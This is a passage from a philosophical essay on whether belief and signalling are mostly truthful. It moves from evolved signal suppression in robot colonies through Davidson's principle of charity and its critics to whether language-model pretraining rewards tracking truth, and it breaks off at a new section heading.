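A simple network of 30 adjustable connections, initially set at random, controlled each robot. Floreano and colleagues ran 100 colonies for 500 generations, copying the settings of the more successful robots with mutations and recombination. The members of a colony were either identical or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best individuals or the best colonies. The researchers ran each of these four combinations 20 times and compared the results with those of robots whose blue lights did not work.

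In three of the four conditions, working lights helped the colonies find more food. When identical robots evolved under selection between colonies, two opposite signalling systems appeared. In 12 runs the robots shone their lights near the food and moved towards blue light. In the other eight they shone them near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. As in the game with the hawk and the snake, the same signal came to mean opposite things, depending on how each population started. Colonies that signalled food did better, scoring about 260 on average, compared with about 197 for those that signalled poison. Once a system was well established in this condition, no population switched to the other.

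The exception was the condition with unrelated robots and selection between individuals, where each robot gained by keeping the others away from the food. These robots evolved to shine their lights far from the food, and their colonies did worse than colonies without lights. Yet in 17 of the 20 runs, robots tended to move towards blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggested that this attraction had evolved early, when robots shone their lights at random and the brightest place was wherever most of them had gathered, usually at the food.

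Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this last condition more closely. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, then fell as robots evolved to shine less near the food. It never reached zero, and the robots were still slightly attracted to blue light after 500 generations. By then, 61.5 per cent of them never shone their lights near the food, but 11.2 per cent shone them there more than half the time.

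Some information survives because suppressing it also weakens the reason for suppressing it. When light says little about where food is, other robots respond little to it, so a robot that shines at the food attracts few competitors and loses little. To check whether frequent mutations were maintaining the signal, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its earlier value in the later generations. Robots then shone near the food about a third less often, but more of them found it, and the amount of information stayed about the same.

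Pure deception would have been hard to sustain here. If lights had appeared only away from food, robots would have done better to avoid them. But once robots avoided lights, a feeding robot could have driven competitors off by switching on its own light, and blue light would have started to indicate food again. About a third of the robots in the final generations did avoid blue light, while others were strongly attracted to it.

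These robots are simple enough that we need not credit them with beliefs or an intention to deceive. *After 150 years of watching* (2022) concludes from the 2007 experiment that even simple systems can show behaviour that functions as deception, so we should compare species by how complex or flexible their deception is. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) considers robots that learn from one another as they work. It relates a swarm's performance to how closely each robot's interests match the group's, and discusses how robots may reduce their own chances of survival to help those with which they share information.

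### From alarms to statements

A receiver loses as much by fleeing from an honest mistake as from a lie. Selection on receivers therefore limits the total number of false signals, whether mistaken or deceptive. Dennett, by contrast, set separate conditions for true belief and for sincere avowal. If a drongo has beliefs about predators, it presumably knows that no predator is present when it gives a false alarm. It can then have accurate beliefs while giving false calls, and its thefts depend on both.

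Human speech has to meet a stricter standard than alarms when mistakes in either direction are equally bad. If a traveller asks whether to turn left or right, and a wrong turn does as much harm as a right one does good, directions are worth following only if they are right more than half the time. Much of what people tell one another is like this, so we have some reason to expect everyday statements to be mostly true. But listeners can also trust a speaker on some subjects, such as the roads, and ignore him on others.

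This also doesn't guarantee that any one speaker is mostly truthful. If every bird called falsely, the calls would change their meaning, but one man who always gave the wrong directions would not change the meaning of "left", because the word gets its meaning from how everyone else uses it. A neighbour who knew him well might learn to turn right whenever he said "left" and always find the way, but what the man said would still be false.

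## The principle of charity and whether it guarantees truth

Suppose a man says "left" whenever the road to town goes right. His neighbours can tell that he is wrong, because they already know what "left" means. A traveller who doesn't know his language could conclude either that he is wrong about the road or that "left" is his word for right. Davidson argued that interpreters can overcome this difficulty only by assuming that speakers are mostly right, a rule known as the principle of charity. He concluded that speakers must in fact be mostly right.

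### From names to whole languages

The principle began as a rule about names. In 1959 the philosopher N. L. Wilson proposed that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. In his example, a man makes five statements about "Caesar". Four, including that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, are true of Julius Caesar. The fifth, that Caesar married Boadicea, is true only of Prasutagus, a British king. The name therefore refers to Julius Caesar, and the man is wrong about the marriage. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, stresses that Wilson wanted to explain what connects a name to a person, not just to help listeners guess whom the speaker means.

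Quine turned the rule into advice for translators in *Word and Object* (1960). He thought that if a translation makes people say something startlingly false, the translator has probably misread their language. Ten years later he recommended a narrower maxim, "Save the obvious". If people standing in the rain refuse to accept a sentence, the translator should not render it as "It is raining". The maxim covers only what nearly everyone would accept without hesitation, so it gives little help with a sentence about witches.

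Davidson applied charity to everything a speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides his principle into two assumptions. The first, coherence, is that the speaker's beliefs fit together rationally. The second, correspondence, is that beliefs, especially perceptual ones, are about the things in the world that cause them. An interpreter can always withdraw a particular ascription of belief, but on Davidson's view she cannot keep interpreting without the principle.

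### Kurt and the rain

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand a German speaker called Kurt, who says "Es regnet". She knows no German and has no independent knowledge of what Kurt believes. Davidson allowed that she can recognise when Kurt holds a sentence true, but whether he does depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes, so she cannot work out either without the other.

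Suppose that she sees Kurt accept "Es regnet" on ten occasions, nine of them rainy, and that he rejects it on ten other occasions, all of them dry. She proceeds in three steps:

1. She records each case, for example that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon and that it is raining near him at the time.
2. She generalises that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and hardly ever otherwise.
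3. She concludes that "Es regnet", when Kurt says it, is true if and only if it is raining near him.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* goes through the same steps with Quine's example of a speaker who says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The second step concerns what the speaker holds true and the third concerns what is true, so the interpreter needs charity to get from one to the other. Without it, she could give "Es regnet" very different meanings:

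| What "Es regnet" means | Kurt is right when he accepts it | Kurt is right when he rejects it | Errors in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| It is not raining | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 19 |
| Two and two make four | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| Water is falling from above | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

If Kurt may have any beliefs at all, all four meanings fit everything he did. If "Es regnet" means that it is not raining, he believes that wet days are dry and dry days are wet. His umbrella does not settle the matter, because he might carry it to keep off the sun. The interpreter can rule out the second meaning if she assumes that Kurt can usually tell what the weather is like. But she cannot get this assumption from the twenty observations, because they fit the first and second meanings equally well.

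The third meaning shows why she also needs to record the times Kurt rejects the sentence. If she had recorded only the ten times he accepted it, "two and two make four" would have made him right all ten times, and "it is raining" only nine.

The fourth meaning fits best, because on the tenth occasion an air conditioner was dripping on Kurt's head. Jackman discusses this kind of mistake as an apparent counterexample to charity, since a rule that maximises truth seems to turn every error into a truth about something else. But his version of the principle applies to all of a speaker's sentences at once, and it gives more weight to commitments the speaker would keep in a conflict. If Kurt looks up, sees the machine and takes back what he said, he keeps his belief that rain comes from clouds and gives up his claim that it was raining. The interpreter should then translate the sentence as "it is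 raining" and attribute one mistake to him.

Davidson accepted that more than one overall interpretation might fit a speaker equally well. He compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers describe the same pattern.

### Truth, humanity and knowledge

Davidson often told interpreters to maximise agreement with the speaker, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this advice misleading. The interpreter asks what she would believe in the speaker's place, and she ascribes a belief she thinks false if that makes better sense of him. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, finds three formulations of the principle of correspondence in Davidson's work: speakers mostly agree with their interpreter, the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and their beliefs, particularly about their surroundings, are mostly true. Ludwig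 prefers the third because only it gives the interpreter a way to begin. If the speaker is usually right about what is in front of him, she can look there to find out what he believes.

In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as a rival to charity. Under this principle, an interpreter should ascribe to a speaker the beliefs, including the errors, that a person would have in the speaker's place. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. A philosopher in the garden, where Paul cannot see him, is drinking the only martini at the party. An interpreter who wanted above all to make Paul right would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter recognises that the glass would have misled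 her too, and takes Paul to be wrong about the man he can see.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis supposed that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his constraints was that Karl should have the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which for Lewis meant roughly those we would have had in Karl's place. This allows for Karl's evidence and training, so if his teachers taught him false astronomy, he may well have false beliefs about the stars.

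Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), proposed that interpreters should maximise knowledge instead of true belief. In Grandy's party example, this also favours the interpretation on which Paul means the man in front of him. Paul can see that man, and so can know that he is standing there with a glass in his hand. If Paul meant the man in the garden, he would be right that the man was a philosopher, but only by luck.

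These versions differ in how much truth they guarantee. An interpreter who must make beliefs mostly true will find mostly true beliefs, but the principle of humanity sets no minimum. If a woman's family and neighbours had lied to her since birth about who she was and what went on outside their village, anyone in her place would be wrong about a great deal, and an interpreter following that principle would say so. Williamson's rule is to attribute as much knowledge as the subject's circumstances allow, which may not be much. Lewis and Grandy can therefore solve the problem of Kurt's two meanings without assuming that every speaker is mostly right. They need only assume that a person standing in the rain would normally notice it.

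Putting oneself in someone else's place works better as a method for finding out what they believe than as an account of what belief is. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears her father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. She might rightly think that he has beliefs about it that she cannot understand. If "he believes that *p*" meant "he is in the state that would make me say that *p*", her thought would contradict itself, because no state of hers would make her say such things.

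### The boy who gave the wrong change

Dennett held that an ideal believer accepts everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich objected with an example in which he buys lemonade from a neighbourhood boy and gets two cents too little in change. His first thought is that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. But a boy who met Dennett's standard, and knew the price and how much Stich had paid, would also know how much change to give.

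Adults fall short of the same standard. In another of Stich's examples, Oscar is a safety engineer whose data logically imply that a factory is about to explode, but nobody could have known of the implication until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the explosion. We excuse Oscar because he did not believe what followed from his data. We could not say this if believers automatically accepted every consequence of their beliefs.

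Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. In his version, the lemonade costs twelve cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush, apologise and hand over two more cents, because we assume he wants to give the right change and thinks he has. But Dennett doubted that we could say exactly what the boy believed as he counted out the coins, such as whether he thought that 25 minus 12 was 11 or that a dime and a penny made 13. Dennett thought that to explain the mistake itself, we have to stop describing the boy's beliefs and look at how he does sums.

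Ludwig makes a similar point about experiments on reasoning. In one, students see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to find out whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side, turning over as few cards as possible. They should turn over the E and the 4, but many choose the E and the 5. We can call this a mistake only if we assume that they understood the instructions, could read the cards and wanted to answer correctly. Ludwig adds that they recognise the mistake when someone explains it.

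So an interpreter can identify an error only if the person she is interpreting has many true beliefs and reasons mostly soundly. But this does not justify Dennett's ideal standard. "He can't subtract yet" is an ordinary explanation of what the boy did, and we understand it without knowing anything about his brain. Even if he gave seven customers out of ten the wrong change, so that most of his beliefs about change were false, we would have no trouble interpreting him.

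The strangeness of a person's errors hinders interpretation more than their number does. Stich imagines a man, Otto, who has to order an evacuation whenever a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, remembers the rule and is paying attention, but says it never occurred to him to give the order. We would look for a hidden motive before we believed him. Stich thinks Quine's advice about translation was meant for cases like this, since Quine warned only against ascribing obvious inconsistencies.

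### Charity with and without evolution

Dennett held that charity works because of natural selection, so on his account charity is a prediction about what evolution produces, and the prediction could be wrong. In criticizing his evolutionary argument, Fodor and Lepore argue that if ascribing beliefs depends on evolutionary explanation, then whether beliefs are mostly true is an empirical question, and philosophers could settle the problem of scepticism by studying fossils.

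Davidson based his argument on interpretation, not evolution. On his view, an interpreter who refuses to be charitable never finds out what the speaker thinks, so she does not discover that the speaker is mostly wrong. Rabbits that run from harmless rustles therefore don't undermine his argument. But the argument also cannot explain why there are creatures we can interpret, which natural selection helps to explain.

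The argument also covers fewer creatures than Dennett's. Davidson held that only creatures with a language have beliefs, so the mouse that avoids the cat has none. If a dog is barking at an oak, we could say it thinks a cat went up the tree, or that it thinks a furry animal with whiskers went up the oak, and it is hard to see what the dog could do to show which description was right. Davidson thought only speech was a rich enough pattern of behaviour to decide such questions. Ludwig identifies this as the weakest premise, and notes that Davidson did not regard the argument as conclusive. Even if it fails, the dog example gives us reason to expect animals' beliefs to be less precise, but no reason to expect them to be false.

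### An interpreter who knows everything

Charity produces agreement between interpreter and speaker, but two people can agree and both be wrong. Suppose Kurt and his interpreter have spent their lives in a city under a dome. Sprinklers in the roof water the streets, and everyone believes the water comes from clouds. The interpreter will find that Kurt agrees with her about where the water comes from, and they will both be mistaken.

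Davidson's first answer was to imagine an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world but has to work out what Kurt means in the usual way:

1. To understand a speaker, any interpreter has to find that they agree about most things.
2. An omniscient interpreter could understand Kurt, and so would find that Kurt mostly agreed with her.
3. All her beliefs are true.
4. So most of Kurt's beliefs are true.

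Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in *Davidson's Theism?* (1985) that the argument shows nothing about our own beliefs unless such an interpreter exists. At most, it shows what our beliefs would be like in a world that contained one, and that world might differ from ours in other ways too. Similarly, every bridge that an infallible inspector approves is safe, but it doesn't follow that an uninspected bridge is safe.

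A defender of Davidson can reply that the omniscient interpreter is only a vivid way of describing what determines belief. Adding a hidden observer would not change anything Kurt says or does, or anything around him. If those facts settle what he believes, then what she would find is true of him whether or not she exists. This seems a good reply to Foley and Fumerton. In terms of the bridge, the defender is claiming that the inspector would approve every possible bridge. Whether that is right depends on whether an interpreter using Davidson's method could understand every possible believer.

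Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, argues that Davidson assumed from the start that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. Given that assumption, it is natural to study belief by asking how interpreters work. Someone who thinks that beliefs are internal states would see no reason to expect this method to reveal what beliefs are. An interpreter may have to assume that a speaker is mostly right before she can make progress, but that doesn't make the assumption true, just as having to search for a lost key where there is light doesn't mean the key is there. Ellis claims only that nothing Davidson wrote about interpretation supports his view of the mind, not that the view is wrong.

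Ludwig compares the problem to Hume's problem of induction. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen. This is reasonable only if nature is uniform, so we cannot show that nature is uniform by pointing out that such expectations are reasonable. Likewise, we cannot show that speakers are mostly right by pointing out that interpretation would otherwise fail, unless we already know that interpretation can succeed. Davidson thought we did know this, because language exists for communication and "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language".

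Ludwig replies that language could serve for communication on a weaker condition, namely that if we had mostly true beliefs and met someone with similar beliefs who could express similar things, we could understand them. Davidson needs the much stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret any other correctly, whatever their circumstances. In practice, we also know that the people we interpret have bodies, minds and surroundings like ours. This helps us understand them, but it does not prove that every speaker's beliefs must be mostly true.

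### Beliefs and their usual causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson came to regret the omniscient interpreter and dropped it from his later work. He relied instead on the correspondence part of charity, which requires an interpreter, in the simplest cases, to take a speaker's beliefs to be about whatever regularly causes them. Ankara University's *Epistemology II*, a set of lecture notes, points out that Davidson went beyond a claim about method, because he held that beliefs must actually be as an interpreter has to understand them. If Kurt's belief is about rain because rain usually causes it, then it will usually be true when he has it. Davidson concluded that belief is "in its nature veridical".

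One difficulty is that every belief has many causes. When Kurt sees a rabbit, light enters his eyes and signals travel along his optic nerve, yet his belief is about the rabbit, not the light or the signals. Davidson compared the solution to triangulation, in which a surveyor fixes the position of a hill by sighting it from two known points. Kurt and his interpreter have different optic nerves, but they both respond to the rabbit and can observe each other's responses, so the rabbit is a cause they share.

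This argument deals better with the city under the dome. People there usually say "Es regnet" because water is falling from the roof, so that is what the sentence means, and Kurt is right nearly every time he says it. But he is still wrong about the clouds, and the argument allows that his whole theory of where the water comes from could be false, along with much else he believes about the world outside. The *Epistemology II* notes infer from Davidson's conclusion that any particular belief is at least likely to be true, but this doesn't hold for beliefs of a kind that is usually false.

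The argument also depends on what counts as a usual cause. Foxes cause almost none of the rustles that alarm a rabbit. If the alarm is about its usual cause, then it is about rustles and is almost always true, whereas by Millikan's rule it is about foxes and is almost always false. Davidson would not have credited a rabbit with beliefs, but people can be as easily alarmed, and their beliefs would also be about different things under the two rules.

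Davidson used the same connection between belief and the world to argue against scepticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that knowledge of our own minds depends on knowledge of other people and of a shared world. If most of our beliefs about the world were false, most of our beliefs about ourselves would be false too, including the belief that we hold those false beliefs. The encyclopedia notes that this may not refute the sceptic, but it makes the sceptic's position much odder.

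### Brains in vats

Philosophers often test such claims by imagining a brain that a scientist keeps alive in a vat, while a computer stimulates its nerves to give it the experiences of an ordinary life. If the brain has always been in the vat, the usual cause of its thoughts about "trees" is some state of the computer. On Davidson's account, those thoughts are then about that state and are mostly true. Colin McGinn objected in *Radical Interpretation and Epistemology* (1986) that the brain has the same experiences as someone looking at a tree. On his view, people normally form beliefs by accepting what their experience presents to them, so the brain wrongly believes that there is a tree.

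In his objection, McGinn assumes that a brain can seem to see a tree without ever having had any contact with one. Davidson could deny this, since he thought that what a mental state is about depends on its causes. They agree about everything that happens to the brain, so describing it more fully wouldn't settle the question. A reader who finds McGinn's description obvious has a reason to reject Davidson's premise, but Davidson didn't have to accept that reason.

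A brain put in the vat only recently is a harder case. Suppose Clara has been a gardener for forty years, and last night someone moved her brain to the vat while she slept. This morning she believes that a robin is sitting on the fence. She learned the word "robin" from real robins, so her belief is about a robin, and it is false. So is every other belief she forms today about her surroundings.

Most of what she believes may still be true. Suppose she has 10,000 beliefs, 9,500 of them about her past, the habits of birds, where towns are and so on, and 500 about what is happening around her now. If only those 500 are false, 95 per cent of her beliefs are true, which is compatible with Davidson's conclusion that belief is mostly true. But she relies on those 500 whenever she decides what to do, and his argument gives her no assurance about any of them. A sceptic can ask whether she can trust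 what she sees this morning without claiming that all her beliefs are false.

If Clara stays in the vat for decades, the computer may become the usual cause of her beliefs about "robins". Those beliefs would then gradually become true, although she would have learned nothing and would notice no change. It is hard to say when this would happen, though a defender of Davidson might reply that meanings often change without a precise date. Still, the example shows that his guarantee of truth can work by changing what a belief is about, rather than by making the believer better at finding out the facts.

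### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys his body and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would have done, but Davidson denied that it had any thoughts or that its words meant anything, because it had no history of contact with the things they seemed to be about. Clara can have false beliefs about robins while she is in the vat because she has such a history. Swampman lacks one, so he has no beliefs about robins, true or false, even when one is sitting in front of him.

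This verdict follows from the rule about usual causes. A cause can be the usual one only if it has operated several times, and nothing has yet happened to Swampman more than once. Anyone who wants the rule's guarantee of truth therefore has to accept that a believer needs a past. The past that matters to Davidson is the individual's own dealings with the world and with other people, not its evolutionary history. Once Swampman has seen a few rabbits and talked about them, his word "rabbit" will have a usual cause, and on this view he could begin to have beliefs about rabbits.

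Dennett would count Swampman as a believer from the start, because we could predict what he did by ascribing Davidson's beliefs to him, and Dennett thinks the origin of an intentional system makes no difference. On this view, many of Swampman's beliefs would be false. He would believe that he was born in Springfield, Massachusetts, in 1917, as Davidson was, and he would be wrong about that, about every school he thought he had attended and about every friend he thought he had met. But he would be right that Springfield is in Massachusetts and that rabbits eat grass, so his beliefs need not be mostly false.

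Swampman is also awkward for the claim that to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it. An interpreter who met him the next day, and knew nothing about the lightning, would understand him as easily as she would have understood Davidson. To deny that Swampman has beliefs, Davidson has to include the speaker's history in a fully informed interpreter's evidence. That is reasonable, but it means that present behaviour does not settle what someone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against making too much of the example, which Davidson described very briefly and later regretted.

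### What charity can establish

The principle of charity is best supported for the beliefs that a person needs in order to have a concept at all. In Ludwig's example, we would not ascribe to a woman the belief that there is a gun in a desk drawer unless we also took her to believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that desks are solid. Similarly, someone who has the concept of red has to believe that red is a colour and that coloured surfaces take up space. Many beliefs like these last two are true whatever the world is like, so a person could still hold them if a demon had deceived her about everything she saw. They may make up a large share of her beliefs but give her no information about her surroundings.

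Beliefs about particular things that we can perceive are less secure. If what a belief is about depends on its usual causes, anyone who can think about rain has probably often been right about rain. This is a reason to expect such beliefs to be true as long as conditions stay as they were when the beliefs acquired their content. It doesn't apply to Clara on her first morning in the vat, and it applies to theories about clouds, gods or distant places only to the extent that those theories are themselves connected to the facts. An interpreter can still understand someone who holds false theories, because the principle of humanity lets the interpreter ascribe errors that she can explain.

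One could still insist that a state counts as a belief only if it belongs to a mostly true system. Fodor and Lepore, arguing against Dennett, reply by inventing "shmeliefs", which guide action and represent the world just as beliefs do but are not required by definition to be mostly true. If beliefs must be mostly true by definition, people who wonder whether they are mostly wrong can ask instead whether they have beliefs or only shmeliefs. To rule out mostly false shmeliefs, Davidson would have to show that no state could represent anything unless most states like it were true. His best attempt is the rule about usual causes, which works only for simple beliefs in a world that has not recently changed.

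## What learning to predict text rewards

Davidson's rule about usual causes is hard to apply to a language model, because in pretraining the model encounters only sentences about rain, never rain itself. People often write that it rained because it did, but they also write it in fiction or because they misremember. Whether the model's internal states come to track the rain or only the sentences depends on which states help it predict text, much as a rabbit's states depend on what helped its ancestors survive.

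### The loss and a popular mistake

Pretraining reduces a quantity called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If the model gave that piece 90 per cent, it loses 0.11 (using natural logarithms). If it gave it 10 per cent, it loses 2.30, and if it gave it one in a million, 13.8. The losses for the pieces of a text add up, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the average over whole texts as

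*L* = E[−log *p̂*(*x*)],

where *x* is a random text from the training data, *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to it, and E means the average. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the text is true.

Suppose that 100 passages contain the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is". Seventy continue with "visible", which is a popular mistake, and thirty with "invisible". If nothing else in the passages distinguishes them, and the model gives "visible" a probability *q* and "invisible" the rest, its average loss is

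−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so the best prediction gives the mistake exactly as much probability as it has in the text.

| Probability given to "visible" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.64 |
| 1% | 3.23 |

A model that was almost certain of the truth would do much worse than one that treated the two words as equally likely.

The model can predict better if it distinguishes between sources. Suppose twenty of the passages come from a space agency, which always writes "invisible", and eighty from quiz books, which write "visible" seventy times and "invisible" ten times. Predicting each source separately reduces the model's average loss from 0.61 to 0.30. The model can do this using only how often each source writes each word, and its loss would not fall further if it also represented what an astronaut on the Moon would see.

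### When it pays to represent the facts

Representing the facts becomes useful when many texts describe the same things independently. Suppose a river runs past thousands of towns, half of them on its east bank and half on its west. A letter writer and a diarist each get a town's bank right four times in five. A gazetteer gets it right 95 per cent of the time, and a satirical guidebook gets it wrong nine times in ten. The model has read the letter and the diary on one town, and both put it on the east bank. If their mistakes are independent, the town is on the east bank with probability

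0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94.

The model should then assign a probability of 90 per cent to the gazetteer saying "east" and 85 per cent to the guidebook saying "west". If it had only memorised statements, it would have none about this town from either book, so it could do no better than 50 per cent.

A model could get some of this benefit by learning how each source's statements correlate with every other source's, without representing the town at all. But twenty sources form 190 pairs, and the model would also need some way to combine them. It is simpler to keep one estimate of where each town is and one record of how accurate each source is. The same estimate helps the model predict the guidebook's falsehoods, so an internal state can track the facts closely and still contribute to false output.

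This depends on the sources being independent. If the letter writer, the diarist and the gazetteer had all copied one old map, the state that best predicted their writing would follow the map, including its errors. Similarly, horoscopes are alike mostly because they draw on the traditions of astrology, so a model predicts them better by learning those traditions than by learning what happens to people born in March.

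It matters how many different uses a belief has, as it did for the lizard that needed both eggs and grubs to do well. A mistake about a town's location would make many predictions worse, because the location affects what people write about its floods, bridges and sunsets. The Great Wall's visibility from the Moon seldom comes up outside lists of surprising facts, where being wrong about it doesn't make predictions worse.

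Some evidence suggests that models represent hidden causes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from an artificial process. The process moved between hidden states that never appeared in the sequences. The networks' internal activity came to encode the probability that an ideal reasoner would have assigned to each hidden state. The experiment does not show whether a model will follow a fact or a widespread myth when both influence what people write.

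### Random errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied a simple version of this question by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others they all followed one false rule for each type of problem.

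Krestnikov compared the probability that models gave the correct solution with the combined probability they gave every wrong solution the error-making program could have produced. If correct and wrong solutions were equally common in training, a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct one half of the total probability. Models with 86 million weights gave it 59 per cent when the errors were random, but only about 49 per cent when they were consistent. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models still gave the correct one 36 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from copying frequencies.

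When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models usually preferred the false answer. They did so in 72 per cent of comparisons when the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when it supplied 80 per cent. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, and making similar swaps for other names. The models showed no preference for the originals.

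The preference for truth over random error was modest, and on the main set of problems it did not appear in models with fewer than 86 million weights. It looks much larger on the usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. The 86-million-weight models passed that test 87 per cent of the time, but a model that copied frequencies would also do well, because it would divide the wrong half of its probability among many different errors. Krestnikov had earlier suggested that models favour truth because it takes less information to store, but has since withdrawn that claim. In larger models, with up to three billion weights, the result depended on whether they could predict which error would appear. When a digit in the problem determined the error, the correct solution's share fell to about 44 per cent.

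These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and they learned the truth rather than one kind of consistent error, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain. Still, the results fit the example of the river. A diarist's slips resemble random errors, which are of little use to a model in predicting the next text. The belief about the Great Wall resembles a false rule because people repeat it in the same form, and training a model to predict text does nothing to correct it.

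### Whether a system that predicts words can track truth

Some critics think that learning to predict text could never make a model sensitive to truth. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences of words without reference to meaning. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others. It may store the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but an encyclopedia stores it too, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally knows it.

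Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that these arguments rest on a mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the mistake as inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favours creatures that pass on their genes and does not favour true beliefs for their own sake, yet people track the truth on some subjects because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict words.

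This is a good reply to the claim that models cannot track truth, but it doesn't show that they do. Levinstein and Herrmann treat that as a question for experiments, including attempts to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. Also, if selection made people reliable about branches but not about gods, the comparison with evolution suggests that learning to predict text would make models reliable about only some subjects.

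Bender and Alexander Koller gave a different argument in 2020. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate what the islanders write about trees, which it has never seen. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. On the sceptical view, the octopus cannot represent the catapult or predict how it works. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that it might form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, but they are unsure whether it would succeed. The number of independent witnesses seems important. Two islanders give the octopus little evidence for testing a guess about catapults, whereas a language model can learn from thousands of accounts by people who never met.

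Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a pretrained model's states may not be beliefs, even if they represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but they argue that a state of a pretrained model is defective only if it predicts the data badly. A false but simpler picture of the world might predict the data better than a true one, in which case it would not be defective. They add that later training that rewards truthfulness could turn such states into beliefs.

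The argument may prove too much, because it would also imply that a mouse has no beliefs. If the process that shaped a state sets its standard of correctness, then a mouse's representation of a cat is defective only if it hinders reproduction. Someone who thinks that reproduction can give a mouse's states the function of being true, because their truth helped mice reproduce, could also say that prediction gives a model's states that function, because their truth helped the model predict text. The example of the simpler false picture matters more for reliability, since it shows that low loss does not guarantee truth even in a model that represents the world in detail.

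### What changes when survival drops out

Dennett's observer on the distant planet could start from what the creatures needed. A pretrained model has no needs, so its training rewards accuracy about poisonous mushrooms more than accuracy about film stars' birthdays only if people write more about the mushrooms. That removes the reason to expect the model to be especially accurate about practical matters. The model also isn't pushed towards false alarms, as the rabbit was because one kind of mistake was worse for it than the other. If the word "fox" comes next 5 per cent of the time, a model gets the lowest loss by giving it a probability of exactly 5 per cent.

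Mistakes do not kill a model, so it can learn from ones that would kill an animal, for example by reading what happened to someone who ate a death cap. But Quine noted that bad reasoners tend to die out, so an animal's existence is some evidence that its states are accurate. We have no such evidence from a model's existence, because bad reasoning would not have killed it.

The most damaging difference for Dennett's argument is that the model's whole environment is text. A hominid who eats a poisonous mushroom because he believes it is safe will be poisoned whatever his neighbours think, but a model that predicts the word "safe" has a low loss whenever the author wrote "safe". The text is still indirectly connected to real mushrooms, because its authors and their informants needed to know which foods were safe to eat. Their everyday statements are probably mostly true, for the same reasons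 that a traveller's directions were worth following, and a model that predicts these statements well will often have to track the facts behind them. This gives no such assurance about subjects on which people are unreliable, and much text, including most novels, was never meant to be true.

Training also differs from evolution in how it makes changes. Mutations are random, and selection keeps those that beat their rivals, so birds that find fruit only three times in ten may stop improving if no rival does better. Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and can keep improving a model that has no rivals. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter for theories like Millikan's, which tie representation to function, because both processes keep what works. If they are right, some states of a model may have the function of tracking facts. We would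 still have to find out how often they do so, because a thing can have a function it rarely performs, as sperm do.

### Why good prediction produces falsehoods

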